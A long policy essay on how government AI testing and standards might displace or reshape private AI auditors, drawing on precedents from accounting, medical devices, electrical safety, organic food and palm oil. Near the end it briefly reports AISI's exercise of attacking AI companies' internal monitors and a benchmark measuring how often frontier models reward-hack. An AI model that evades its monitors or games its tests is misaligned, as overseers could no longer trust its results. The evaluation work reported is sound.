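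Frontier evaluators are scarcer than accountants and take time to train. If a law required every frontier developer to buy a deep audit, evaluators might be busy or more expensive when hospitals and banks wanted an ordinary business system tested, even though the law didn't cover those buyers. Most of Britain's specialist AI assurance firms already sell to finance and the life sciences, so in the longer run a small firm that failed to get a frontier licence could still have customers. A non-profit evaluator that exists to study the most capable models couldn't switch so easily, because its donors fund the work it would have lost.

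Outsiders can't always establish why auditors leave a market. More than twenty years after the Act, *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, in the trade publication Going Concern, discussed mid-sized firms such as Armanino and CLA that had recently given up SEC audits. The publication suspects that some wanted private equity investment, which is hard to combine with an audit practice, and weren't simply trying to avoid the board's oversight. Likewise, a count of AI evaluators that leave after a new rule won't by itself show how many left because of it.

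### What an audit tells outsiders when nobody can refuse it

Britain provides a direct test of loss of signal because it reversed the usual sequence, moving from mandatory audits to voluntary ones. A large group of private companies had to have an audit in 2003, but in 2004 the government raised the size threshold and let them choose. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), Lennox and Pittman used this change and a sample of 5,139 companies to find out what outsiders learn from the choice itself. Lennox gives the main figures in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an ISCA article for accountants in Singapore.

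| | Kept the audit in 2004 | Dropped the audit in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 3,440 (67%) | 1,699 (33%) |
| Average audit fee in 2003 | £5,680 | £4,270 |
| Change in credit rating | Improved | Worsened |

The companies that kept their audit matter most for this question. Their credit ratings improved, even though they were audited in both years and creditors had no more assurance about their accounts than before. The improvement remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for the state of the economy and for changes in each company's size and performance. The difference was that outsiders could now see that these companies wanted to be audited, which they couldn't tell when audits were compulsory.

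The fall in ratings among companies that dropped the audit is harder to interpret. Dropping it showed that they were less keen on scrutiny and also removed that scrutiny, and either could explain a lower rating.

Compulsory audits still increased auditors' income. Multiplying average fees by the number of companies suggests that those that dropped their audits had been paying about 27% of the sample's audit fees. Two thirds of the companies kept their audits in the first year, but *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013), another British study, found a trend away from audit over time. The companies most likely to buy an audit voluntarily were riskier, wanted to raise capital or had larger conflicts between owners and managers. A public rule can therefore increase a certifier's income while removing what a private certificate signals about the company that buys it.

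The fees also suggest that audits can differ even when the law requires them. Companies that kept the audit once it became voluntary had paid more for it while it was mandatory than companies that later dropped it, even after the researchers controlled for size and other factors. Lennox's article interprets this as a sign that the reluctant companies had been buying the cheapest audit they could. An AI developer that wants to stand out under a mandatory regime could buy a more thorough audit than the law requires, provided that customers can see the difference.

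American auditing provides a second, rougher test. In 1977, after criticism in Congress, the accountants' professional body set up a voluntary programme in which peers reviewed each participating firm at least once every three years. Too few firms joined, but small firms opposed making it compulsory. Members voted the idea down once before accepting it in January 1988, with the SEC threatening to send in government inspectors if they refused. Löhlein found that while reviews were voluntary, financial markets treated reviewed firms as better than unreviewed ones. Once all members needed a review, the reports had only a marginal effect on financial experts' judgement, and companies' audit committees ignored them when choosing an auditor.

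Compulsion explains part of that, but the reviews also had faults. More than 90% of reviewed firms chose another audit firm as their reviewer, and some switched reviewers after a bad result. Outsiders could tell whether a firm had been reviewed but could learn little from the result. The programme had been informative almost entirely because some firms stayed out, so outsiders learned little from it once every firm had to take part.

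The public board's inspections, which are also compulsory, seem to have been better received. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight of their auditors had begun, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. Another study in Löhlein's survey found that when the board published its inspection reports, the shares of the inspected firms' clients moved about 29% as much as they do on an earnings announcement. But one study found no link between the number of weaknesses in a report and the clients an audit firm gained or lost. That may be because the board gives no overall grade. In one survey, 76% of the audit firms with clean reports wanted it to introduce one.

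A rule that everyone has to satisfy can either remove information or add it. Once the British government required companies to buy audits, outsiders could no longer tell which companies would have done so voluntarily. The American board inspected auditors and published what it found, which gave outsiders a way to compare them. A licence for AI auditors could preserve some of the signal if the licensing body published its findings on each firm, but would lose most of it if the body published only a list of licensed firms.

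The British evidence is a good guide to how buyers interpret a voluntary choice, but it comes from thousands of similar companies and a credit rating that covers all of them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and their customers already know a good deal about each one from the news. A refusal to be audited would itself make headlines. Voluntary audits may therefore give customers less new information about these developers than they did about small British companies, and a mandate would then suppress less information.

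### Why American device makers mostly ignored private inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has twice let private organisations share the work. A 1997 statute let accredited organisations review applications for many low-risk and moderate-risk devices, and a 2002 statute let them inspect certain factories in the FDA's place. Both programmes were voluntary for manufacturers, which chose and paid the private organisation.

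Neither attracted much business. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the inspection scheme in 2007 and 2008 and found that private organisations had carried out only a handful of inspections since it began. It attributed this mostly to manufacturers' incentives. They had to pay for a private inspection, while the FDA's was free. Inviting a private inspector also brought forward a visit that might otherwise be years away and that could end in enforcement action. The advantages of a private inspection were that a company could choose the date and, if it sold in several countries, might satisfy more than one regulator with a single visit.

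The scheme for reviewing applications had a different weakness. The private reviewer only made a recommendation, and the FDA made the final decision. FDA staff often repeated the reviewer's work, so a manufacturer could pay for a review without being sure it would save time. In a 2017 fee agreement with the industry, the agency committed to stop routinely repeating that work.

Here crowding out kept a private trade from growing. Few firms left because few had built a business. The public service was cheaper and carried more authority, so private firms gained little from being allowed to compete with it.

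Frontier AI developers, like device makers, guard technical secrets and have reason to fear what an inspector with a duty to report might find. If they can choose between a paid private audit and a free, infrequent government check, many will wait for the government. But device makers worked under an established regulator whose approval they needed before they could sell. Most frontier developers need no such approval, and several now want outside evaluators for reputational reasons. The American experience is more relevant to a future licensing agency that does its own testing and merely permits private help.

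### The European shortage of device certifiers

Europe gave private certifiers of medical devices a far stronger position, but their number later fell sharply. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. No government office competes with these bodies. The EU had more than 80 of them in the early 2010s.

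The number of notified bodies began to fall after 2013, when a scandal over faulty French breast implants led the EU to check them more strictly. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, raised the requirements for expertise and independence and made every existing body apply again for designation. Brexit removed the British bodies. When the Regulation took full effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies held a designation under it, and manufacturers needed them to replace thousands of older certificates.

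Certification commonly took more than a year. Some manufacturers warned that they would withdraw devices from Europe, and small companies complained that they couldn't find a certifier willing to take them on. In 2023 the EU relented and let many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50 by late 2024.

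Certifiers left the market because they needed a new licence and approvals were slow. The EU withdrew the old designations on a schedule that assumed new ones would arrive in time, and they didn't. The loss was severe but partly temporary. A lack of customers was not the cause, as the remaining certifiers had more work than they could handle. Some of those that left probably should have, since the implant scandal was partly about a certifier's poor supervision.

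A delay of this length would do more damage in AI. A hip implant may stay on the market for a decade, so its manufacturer can survive an 18-month wait for a certificate. A frontier developer may have replaced its model twice in that time, so a licensed auditor with a long waiting list couldn't keep up. A government could reduce the risk by letting existing evaluators continue under provisional recognition while it examines their applications. The small number of developers also helps, because even a few licensed auditors might be able to serve ten clients, whereas 20 notified bodies had to serve a whole industry.

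### How electrical testing became compulsory and stayed private

American electrical safety is the closest example of a rule that expanded a private trade. Underwriters Laboratories had tested electrical goods since the 1890s, at first for insurers, who paid for fire damage. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, required employers to use approved equipment. Its rules named Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, an insurers' laboratory, as examples of organisations that could approve it. MET, a smaller laboratory, challenged this in court. In 1988 OSHA set up a formal programme under which any organisation that meets its criteria can become a "nationally recognised testing laboratory".

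The agency evaluates the laboratories and leaves the equipment testing to them. It examines whether a laboratory has the staff and facilities, is independent of the manufacturers, and inspects factories after certifying their products. Recognition applies to particular test standards, so a laboratory may be able to certify power tools but not hospital equipment. The manufacturer picks a recognised laboratory and pays it. About 20 organisations now hold recognition, including Intertek, the Canadian body CSA and several German TÜV companies. Underwriters Laboratories lost its privileged place in the rules but remained the best-known testing laboratory.

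OSHA's rule guaranteed demand for the laboratories, and most of the standards they apply still come from private organisations, including Underwriters Laboratories itself, so neither exit nor absorption describes this case well. The marks did become somewhat less informative, because the rule makes a mark compulsory and OSHA accepts any recognised one. Laboratories compete on price, speed, and how well retailers and local inspectors know their mark.

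OSHA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. The laboratories already had written tests with clear results when the programme began, and a power drill that passes this year will pass next year if the factory doesn't change it. Thousands of manufacturers needed approvals, which was enough work for 20 laboratories. If ten frontier developers were divided among 20 recognised auditors, each auditor would have an average of half a client. OSHA's method of recognising laboratories one test at a time may be easier to copy. A small evaluator good at testing for cyberattack skills could get recognition for that alone, without proving that it can audit a whole company.

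## When does a government standard replace a private one?

American electrical laboratories kept both their business and the private standards they test against. Under absorption, a certifier keeps its business but loses its standard, and nobody then checks Heron for whatever the official standard leaves out. A government can cause absorption by taking over writing the standard or by requiring every certifier to use a single label. It can also issue its own standard to compete with the private one, which has been less damaging.

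### Audit standards after Enron

Until 2003 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional body, wrote the standards for auditing American companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that power over audits of public companies. The Act allowed the board to adopt standards proposed by a professional group, so the institute might have kept drafting them, but in April 2003 the board decided to write them itself. The Act had already limited the profession's influence by requiring that exactly two of the board's five members be current or former certified public accountants and that the Securities and Exchange Commission approve every standard.

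The board had no standards of its own at first, so it adopted the institute's standards, as they stood on 16 April 2003, on an interim basis. From May 2004, auditors of public companies had to state in their reports that they had followed the board's standards, although the institute had written most of the text. Twenty years later, the board was still replacing some of the interim standards.

The institute still writes the standards for audits of private companies and many non-profits, and these have diverged from the board's. Since 2019 the board has required auditors of large public companies to describe the matters that involved their most difficult judgements. Under the institute's standards, auditors of private companies report such matters only if the client engages them to.

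Many small firms stopped auditing public companies in these years, but auditing stayed private. The profession did lose the power to revise the rules. Auditors could tolerate slow revision because the basic task of checking a company's accounts changes slowly. A frontier AI evaluator that found a flaw in an official test would be worse off, because it might have to keep using the test on several new models while it waited for a correction.

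### Organic food and the limit on asking for more

Private groups also wrote the first American organic standards. California Certified Organic Farmers started in 1973. By the 1990s, dozens of private and state certifiers were applying rules that differed in detail, so one might refuse an ingredient that another had approved. Parts of the industry wanted a national standard, and Congress ordered one in 1990. The Department of Agriculture's rules took full effect in October 2002.

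Since then, all but the smallest farms have needed approval from an accredited certifier before they can sell food as organic. These certifiers, which the law calls "certifying agents", inspect farms and charge fees, but the department decides what they inspect for. A certifier may keep its own logo, but it can't require farms to go beyond the federal rules to use it. The only exception is for states whose stricter rules the department has approved. Farmers may still choose to exceed the rules and advertise that they do.

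The limit serves the sensible purpose of giving the word "organic" one meaning across the country. Certifiers must also accept each other's decisions, so a baker can buy organic flour without checking who certified it. But the limit stopped certifiers from competing over how strict their organic standards were. California Certified Organic Farmers, still one of the largest certifiers in the country, now applies the government's standard.

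National politics also began to affect the standard. The department issued stricter animal welfare rules in January 2017, withdrew them under a new administration in 2018 and issued another version in 2023. It has also let certifiers approve hydroponic crops, which grow without soil, although its own advisory board recommended against this in 2010. A certifier that disagreed could decline hydroponic growers as clients, but it couldn't offer a stricter organic certificate.

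Critics of these decisions created new labels with requirements beyond those of the official one. The Real Organic Project, which farmers founded in 2018, requires crops to grow in soil. Regenerative Organic Certified, which the Rodale Institute and the companies Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's helped to create, adds requirements on soil health, animal welfare and workers. Both require the federal certificate first, so a farm that wants either label has to go through two sets of checks. Private standards can therefore come back after the state has taken over a label, but these took about 16 years to appear and cover a small minority of organic farms.

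### Two standards for palm oil

Indonesia's government left a private palm oil standard in place and created a rival. Environmental groups, growers and consumer goods companies had founded the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil in 2004, and growers began selling oil under its certificate in 2008. The government launched its own scheme, Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil, in 2011. That year the main association of Indonesian growers left the roundtable and backed the official scheme.

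The official scheme is compulsory and consists largely of existing Indonesian law, while the roundtable's is voluntary and stricter. A joint study by the agriculture ministry and the roundtable, published in 2016, found that the two schemes differed on the protection of valuable habitats, the procedure for new plantations and the consent of local communities. In 2018 the roundtable tightened its rules on clearing forest.

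Many foreign buyers didn't treat the two certificates as equivalent, which gave growers a reason to pay for the harder one. European food manufacturers had promised their customers oil that met the roundtable's standard, and the Indonesian government couldn't release them from that promise. The roundtable still certifies about a fifth of the world's palm oil. It is weaker in markets such as India and China, where buyers have been less willing to pay extra, so a grower who sells mainly there may hold only the compulsory certificate.

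Certifiers benefited from the rivalry between the two schemes. Private companies carry out the audits for both, and some, such as Mutuagung Lestari, are approved under both and can audit the same plantation for each.

### What a standard-setter loses when its text becomes law

Bodies such as ASTM International and the National Fire Protection Association fund much of their work by selling copies of their standards. When a government makes a standard part of the law, more people need to read it, which should increase sales. But those readers can argue that nobody should have to pay to read the law.

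Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, acted on that argument by posting standards that government regulations had incorporated. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that posting them for non-commercial purposes was fair use under copyright law. The standards bodies argued that free copies would destroy the income that supports their work. If they are right, governments would have to pay for standards or write them. The judges found the evidence of financial harm equivocal. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about 15 years, yet the bodies offered no economic analysis of their losses, and ASTM's sales had risen. Private bodies also update their standards faster than regulators update the rules that cite them, so an engineer who needs the current edition often still has to buy it.

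In 2018, Public.Resource.Org and another non-profit asked the European Commission for the toy-safety standards that apply to chemistry sets, and the Commission refused. These were harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a product that meets a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-588/21 P that this legal effect makes the standards part of EU law (*The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the Commission's refusal.

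The applicants' lawyers predicted that national standards bodies would no longer be able to sell these documents, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, disagreed. Their statement, in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), says that the judgment left copyright in place and that copyright may still stop people from reproducing a document they have obtained. That is correct, but the right to sell a text is worth less once customers can read it for free.

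A Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged cigarette tests that an EU directive takes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that access to such standards must be free of charge and that the EU must bear the cost of providing it (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment (*CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach*, 2026). A standard-setter whose text becomes European law may therefore lose paying readers and gain public money, which would make it more dependent on the government.

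The European Commission proposed in October 2026 to make all harmonised standards free. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports that this covers about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards, or about 14%, and that the Commission considers them a small part of the standards bodies' income. Their share of the total is consistent with that view, but they may sell better than other standards because companies need them to comply with the law. The Commission also notes that ETSI, the telecoms standards body, already gives its standards away. The European Parliament and the member states still have to examine the proposal.

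ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have been less accommodating than the European bodies, and sued the European Commission in December 2024 over a decision to release standards that they own. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue, among other things, that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest in disclosing harmonised standards extends to international ones.

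This matters for bodies that earn their money by selling documents, but it would hardly affect METR, which depends on donors, or a certifier that earns its money from audits.

### Why Europe wrote its own AI management standard

The international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, had been available for several months when the EU's AI Act became law in 2024. European standards bodies still wrote a separate draft standard, prEN 18286.

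ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with objectives that it largely sets for itself, and allows the organisation to leave out some of the suggested controls if it justifies doing so. Article 17 of the AI Act gives less choice. It requires anyone who provides a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system that includes plans for monitoring the product after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with regulators. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the draft of October 2025 turned Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit.

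*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by adamleonsmith, calls the draft "home-grown" but says the same committee was also drafting a joint text with ISO and the IEC. So the Europeans weren't avoiding ISO texts altogether. The problem with ISO/IEC 42001 was that it didn't fit the law.

The final version, EN 18286:2026, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first European standard to support the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. That reference gives the standard legal force. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17. They may comply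 in other ways, but then they have to prove it themselves.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no such presumption, but it has kept its commercial value so far. CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies that advertise one. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, using the ISO certificate to reassure customers around the world and the European standard to satisfy the law. Large companies can afford both, but small vendors may struggle to.

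CEPA's forecast is plausible, but it won't really be tested until the duties begin. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that happens on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates partly because the standards were late. Before those dates, a European buyer has little reason to ask for the new standard in place of the ISO certificate. Afterwards, a small supplier that sells only in Europe might drop the certificate, while one with American customers would probably keep it.

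The new standard may create less work for certifiers than its legal status suggests, because providers can assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The standard applies to providers of high-risk systems, whereas general-purpose models like Heron fall under a separate chapter of the Act. It therefore does not replace the tests that frontier evaluators run.

### Can American law adopt whatever a private body writes?

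The US government could try to avoid these problems by requiring developers to meet a private standard and letting the private body revise it. The Constitution makes that difficult, because under the private non-delegation doctrine Congress can't give government power to a private organisation that the government doesn't control.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services. A private non-profit administers the fund and forecasts how much it will need. The forecast counts as approved if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. The challengers argued that the non-profit was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because the non-profit is subordinate to the Commission, which can revise the forecasts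 and makes the final decision. Justice Jackson wrote separately that she doubted the doctrine was valid.

Letting a private body write binding rules can be unconstitutional if the government has too little control over them, as a dispute over horse racing shows. Congress had let a private authority write safety rules for the sport, and the Federal Trade Commission could check only that they were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this was unconstitutional. Within weeks, Congress gave the Commission power to change the rules. The court later accepted that the amendment had fixed this problem, but it still objected to the authority's enforcement powers.

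These cases allow wide use of private AI standards, provided that an agency can overrule them. A federal law requiring developers to follow "the latest version" of an evaluator's protocol would be risky, while an agency rule that adopted one dated version would be much safer. Federal regulations can already incorporate only a specific edition of a private standard, and later revisions don't apply until the agency adopts them. The doctrine therefore protects democratic control but prevents the text from updating automatically. The validity of state laws on AI verifiers would depend on each state's constitution, and some state courts have their own doctrines.

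### Conditions under which private standards lose

Government standards displaced private ones most completely where there was one official label, no credit for exceeding it, and state control of revisions.

| | Official label | Credit for exceeding it | Control of revisions | Fate of the private standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public-company audits | One | None in the standard audit report | The oversight board, with SEC approval | Replaced, but survives for private companies |
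| US organic food | One | None on the official seal | The Department of Agriculture | Replaced, with stricter private labels much later |
| Indonesian palm oil | One at home, beside a private rival | From some foreign buyers | Each scheme controls its own | Survives where buyers ask for it |
| US workplace electrical equipment | None, as any recognised laboratory's mark will do | From buyers who prefer a particular mark | Mostly private bodies | Survives |
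| EU high-risk AI | One, the CE mark | None in law | European standards bodies, subject to the Commission | ISO/IEC 42001 survives as a commercial credential |

The European AI case comes close to meeting all three conditions, yet the ISO certificate still has customers. Like the palm-oil roundtable, it is valued by buyers whom the regulating government doesn't control. American organic certifiers sold mainly to Americans, so they couldn't rely on foreign buyers. A private standard for frontier models could, because developers sell worldwide and a certificate that satisfies a Japanese bank doesn't depend on American or European law.

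Control of revisions would be the most damaging of the three for frontier AI. In the EU, the Commission requests harmonised standards, reviews them and decides whether to publish the reference, according to the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog. Outsiders have trouble following this process, and the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness. A European standard takes six years to develop on average. The October proposal aims for four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, and would clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" if a standard isn't ready. Even at four years, a test written for Heron would become official long after Larch had stopped selling it.

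## What happens to private auditors when government tests the models itself?

A government that tests models itself doesn't have to wait years for an official standard. Its engineers can write a test for Heron in the same month that Larch finishes training the model, and they don't have to charge for the test. Britain and the United States run such tests by agreement with developers. China requires an official review before a company can offer a chatbot to the public.

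### The British and American testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the older name.

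| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Testing | More than 30 frontier systems in two years | Public assessments include DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
| Fee to the developer | None | None |

The British budget and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI). The count of systems comes from the Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the institute's review of 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because AP counts only CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million, while Transformer adds half of a two-year loan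 from a government technology fund.

Developers pay in other ways. They give up staff time, hand an unreleased model to outsiders and may have to delay a launch.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reproduces the announcement. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the web page about the agreements the same month without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of that instruction (Budd (2026)).

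Government testers still published some of their work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July the AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation with CAISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST has also issued guidance under the centre's new name on handling incidents during training and evaluation. None of this would help a hospital much in choosing between American models.

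CAISI may get more money, though probably not soon. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the work the administration has assigned it. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million. Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it, according to FedScoop, because he couldn't yet know what the centre would need.

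### Where the public testers help private ones

AISI started in 2023 as a small taskforce and relied from the beginning on private partners, including the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals (later METR). Apollo Research joined soon afterwards. AISI has since built its own testing teams but still funds outsiders. It offers more than £15 million in grants, and its Alignment Project chose 60 projects in February 2026. Those grants pay for research on making models behave as intended, so they don't replace audit fees from developers.

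AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. METR switched to Inspect in January 2026 from Vivaria, a program it had built itself. Free software reduces the capital a small evaluator needs to start. But if private testers all depend on one government's tool, they may miss the same problems.

The American centre offers its partners less. According to NIST, it has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. It also works with Scale AI, a private company that supplies data and tests to developers. Under American law, an agency can contribute staff and facilities to such a research agreement but can't pay its partner. The partner gets expertise and a government connection, which may help it win other clients.

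Scale's first result under this arrangement, in October 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own unpublished tests, because models learn the widely used ones. This is a fair technical point, but it also favours Scale, which writes such tests. Meta, a frontier developer, owns nearly half of Scale.

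Government testers compete with private ones most directly for people. AISI's technical staff have worked at companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to join as employees or guest researchers.

AISI and METR also do some of the same work. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, much as a METR researcher had done at Anthropic. METR announced large new donor commitments the following month, which suggests that free public testing was not driving donors away. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and a small firm that sells routine tests for a fee could be doing much worse.

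### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the full text of an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 covers testing frontier models.

It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The process includes a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

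The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. If Larch joins, it can ask whether Heron, still in training, is a covered model. If it is, Larch can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which Larch and the government then choose together. These partners might be power companies or banks that want to fix weaknesses in their software before criminals can use Heron to find them.

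News reports often describe this period as the 30 days before release, but the order counts it back from the model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so on paper Larch can ignore the process. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives practical reasons for joining, such as a say in who the trusted partners are and credibility with national security agencies.

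The order gives private evaluators no role. They can't run a classified benchmark without the government's help, and an evaluator that isn't a trusted partner might get access to a model later than it does now. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not whether Heron deceives its users or who can copy its weights.

### Did the order work as a licence?

Dean Ball contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan while working in the White House. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he wrote later in June, he argues that the order established a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew. As examples, he notes that the administration had cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the administration's request.

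*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two interventions, a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models and a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. Both ended before the administration finished its testing framework at the start of August. Ball was therefore too pessimistic in expecting the government to refuse every general release until it had a standard it found reassuring.

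Ball is right that for some weeks the government could decide whether Americans used a new frontier model, but the June order didn't give it that power. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models with an export control order issued under separate powers, and OpenAI complied with a request about GPT-5.6. Section 3(c) of the June order limits only what agencies may do under section 3, so it doesn't take away powers that the government holds under other laws.

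Test results seem to have played only a small part in persuading officials to relent. CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The Treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A private auditor's certificate would probably have made no more difference than CAISI's tests did.

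A private auditor's report could be valuable if officials agreed to accept it. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a nineteen-day shutdown uses up about a sixth of it. Larch would pay well for a report that could shorten such a delay.

Ball wants private auditors to check developers, government to approve the auditors, and security agencies to keep running their own tests. He argues that private bodies can pay more than government, buy computing power faster and change their methods more easily. AISI's size and recruitment suggest a government can overcome some of these obstacles if it spends enough. Ball discloses that he is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers, and that OpenAI was about to employ him. Fathom would gain if Congress followed his advice, and OpenAI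 had a model held back when he wrote. The public record confirms his account of the two interventions, but his forecast and his remedy deserve more caution.

### What a secret review leaves for private auditors

An official told CBS News on 3 August that the framework was complete (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House still hadn't published it weeks later. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

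The review is secret, so buyers learn almost nothing from it, and a private report is worth about as much to them as before. That would change if buyers came to believe that no powerful model reached the market without official approval. They would then feel reassured just because Heron was available, perhaps more than a secret test justifies.

Secrecy also deprives private firms of work they usually get when a government sets a standard. If the threshold were public, an evaluator could sell Larch a practice test and help it correct problems before the official one. De Mooy notes that American export rules have long included public technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The same approach would give private testers a known threshold to prepare clients for.

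The private tester Gray Swan now publishes safety results for frontier models, which CAISI no longer does. Gray Swan, which also sells evaluations to AI developers and works with governments, launched a public tracker of the results in December 2026 (Gray Swan (2026)). It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker NVIDIA. One of the 17 measures "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI did this between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time.

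Gray Swan says in its own press release that it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. However, the companies it ranks are also potential clients. Anyone may reuse the results, including a hospital that could never have commissioned the tests. The launch doesn't prove that CAISI's silence led to the tracker, since Gray Swan might have built it anyway.

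The White House kept its own test secret, but it has also encouraged private audits. In September, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The promise is voluntary, but it suggests that officials who test models themselves don't expect to do all the checking.

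### Bills that would let the government say no

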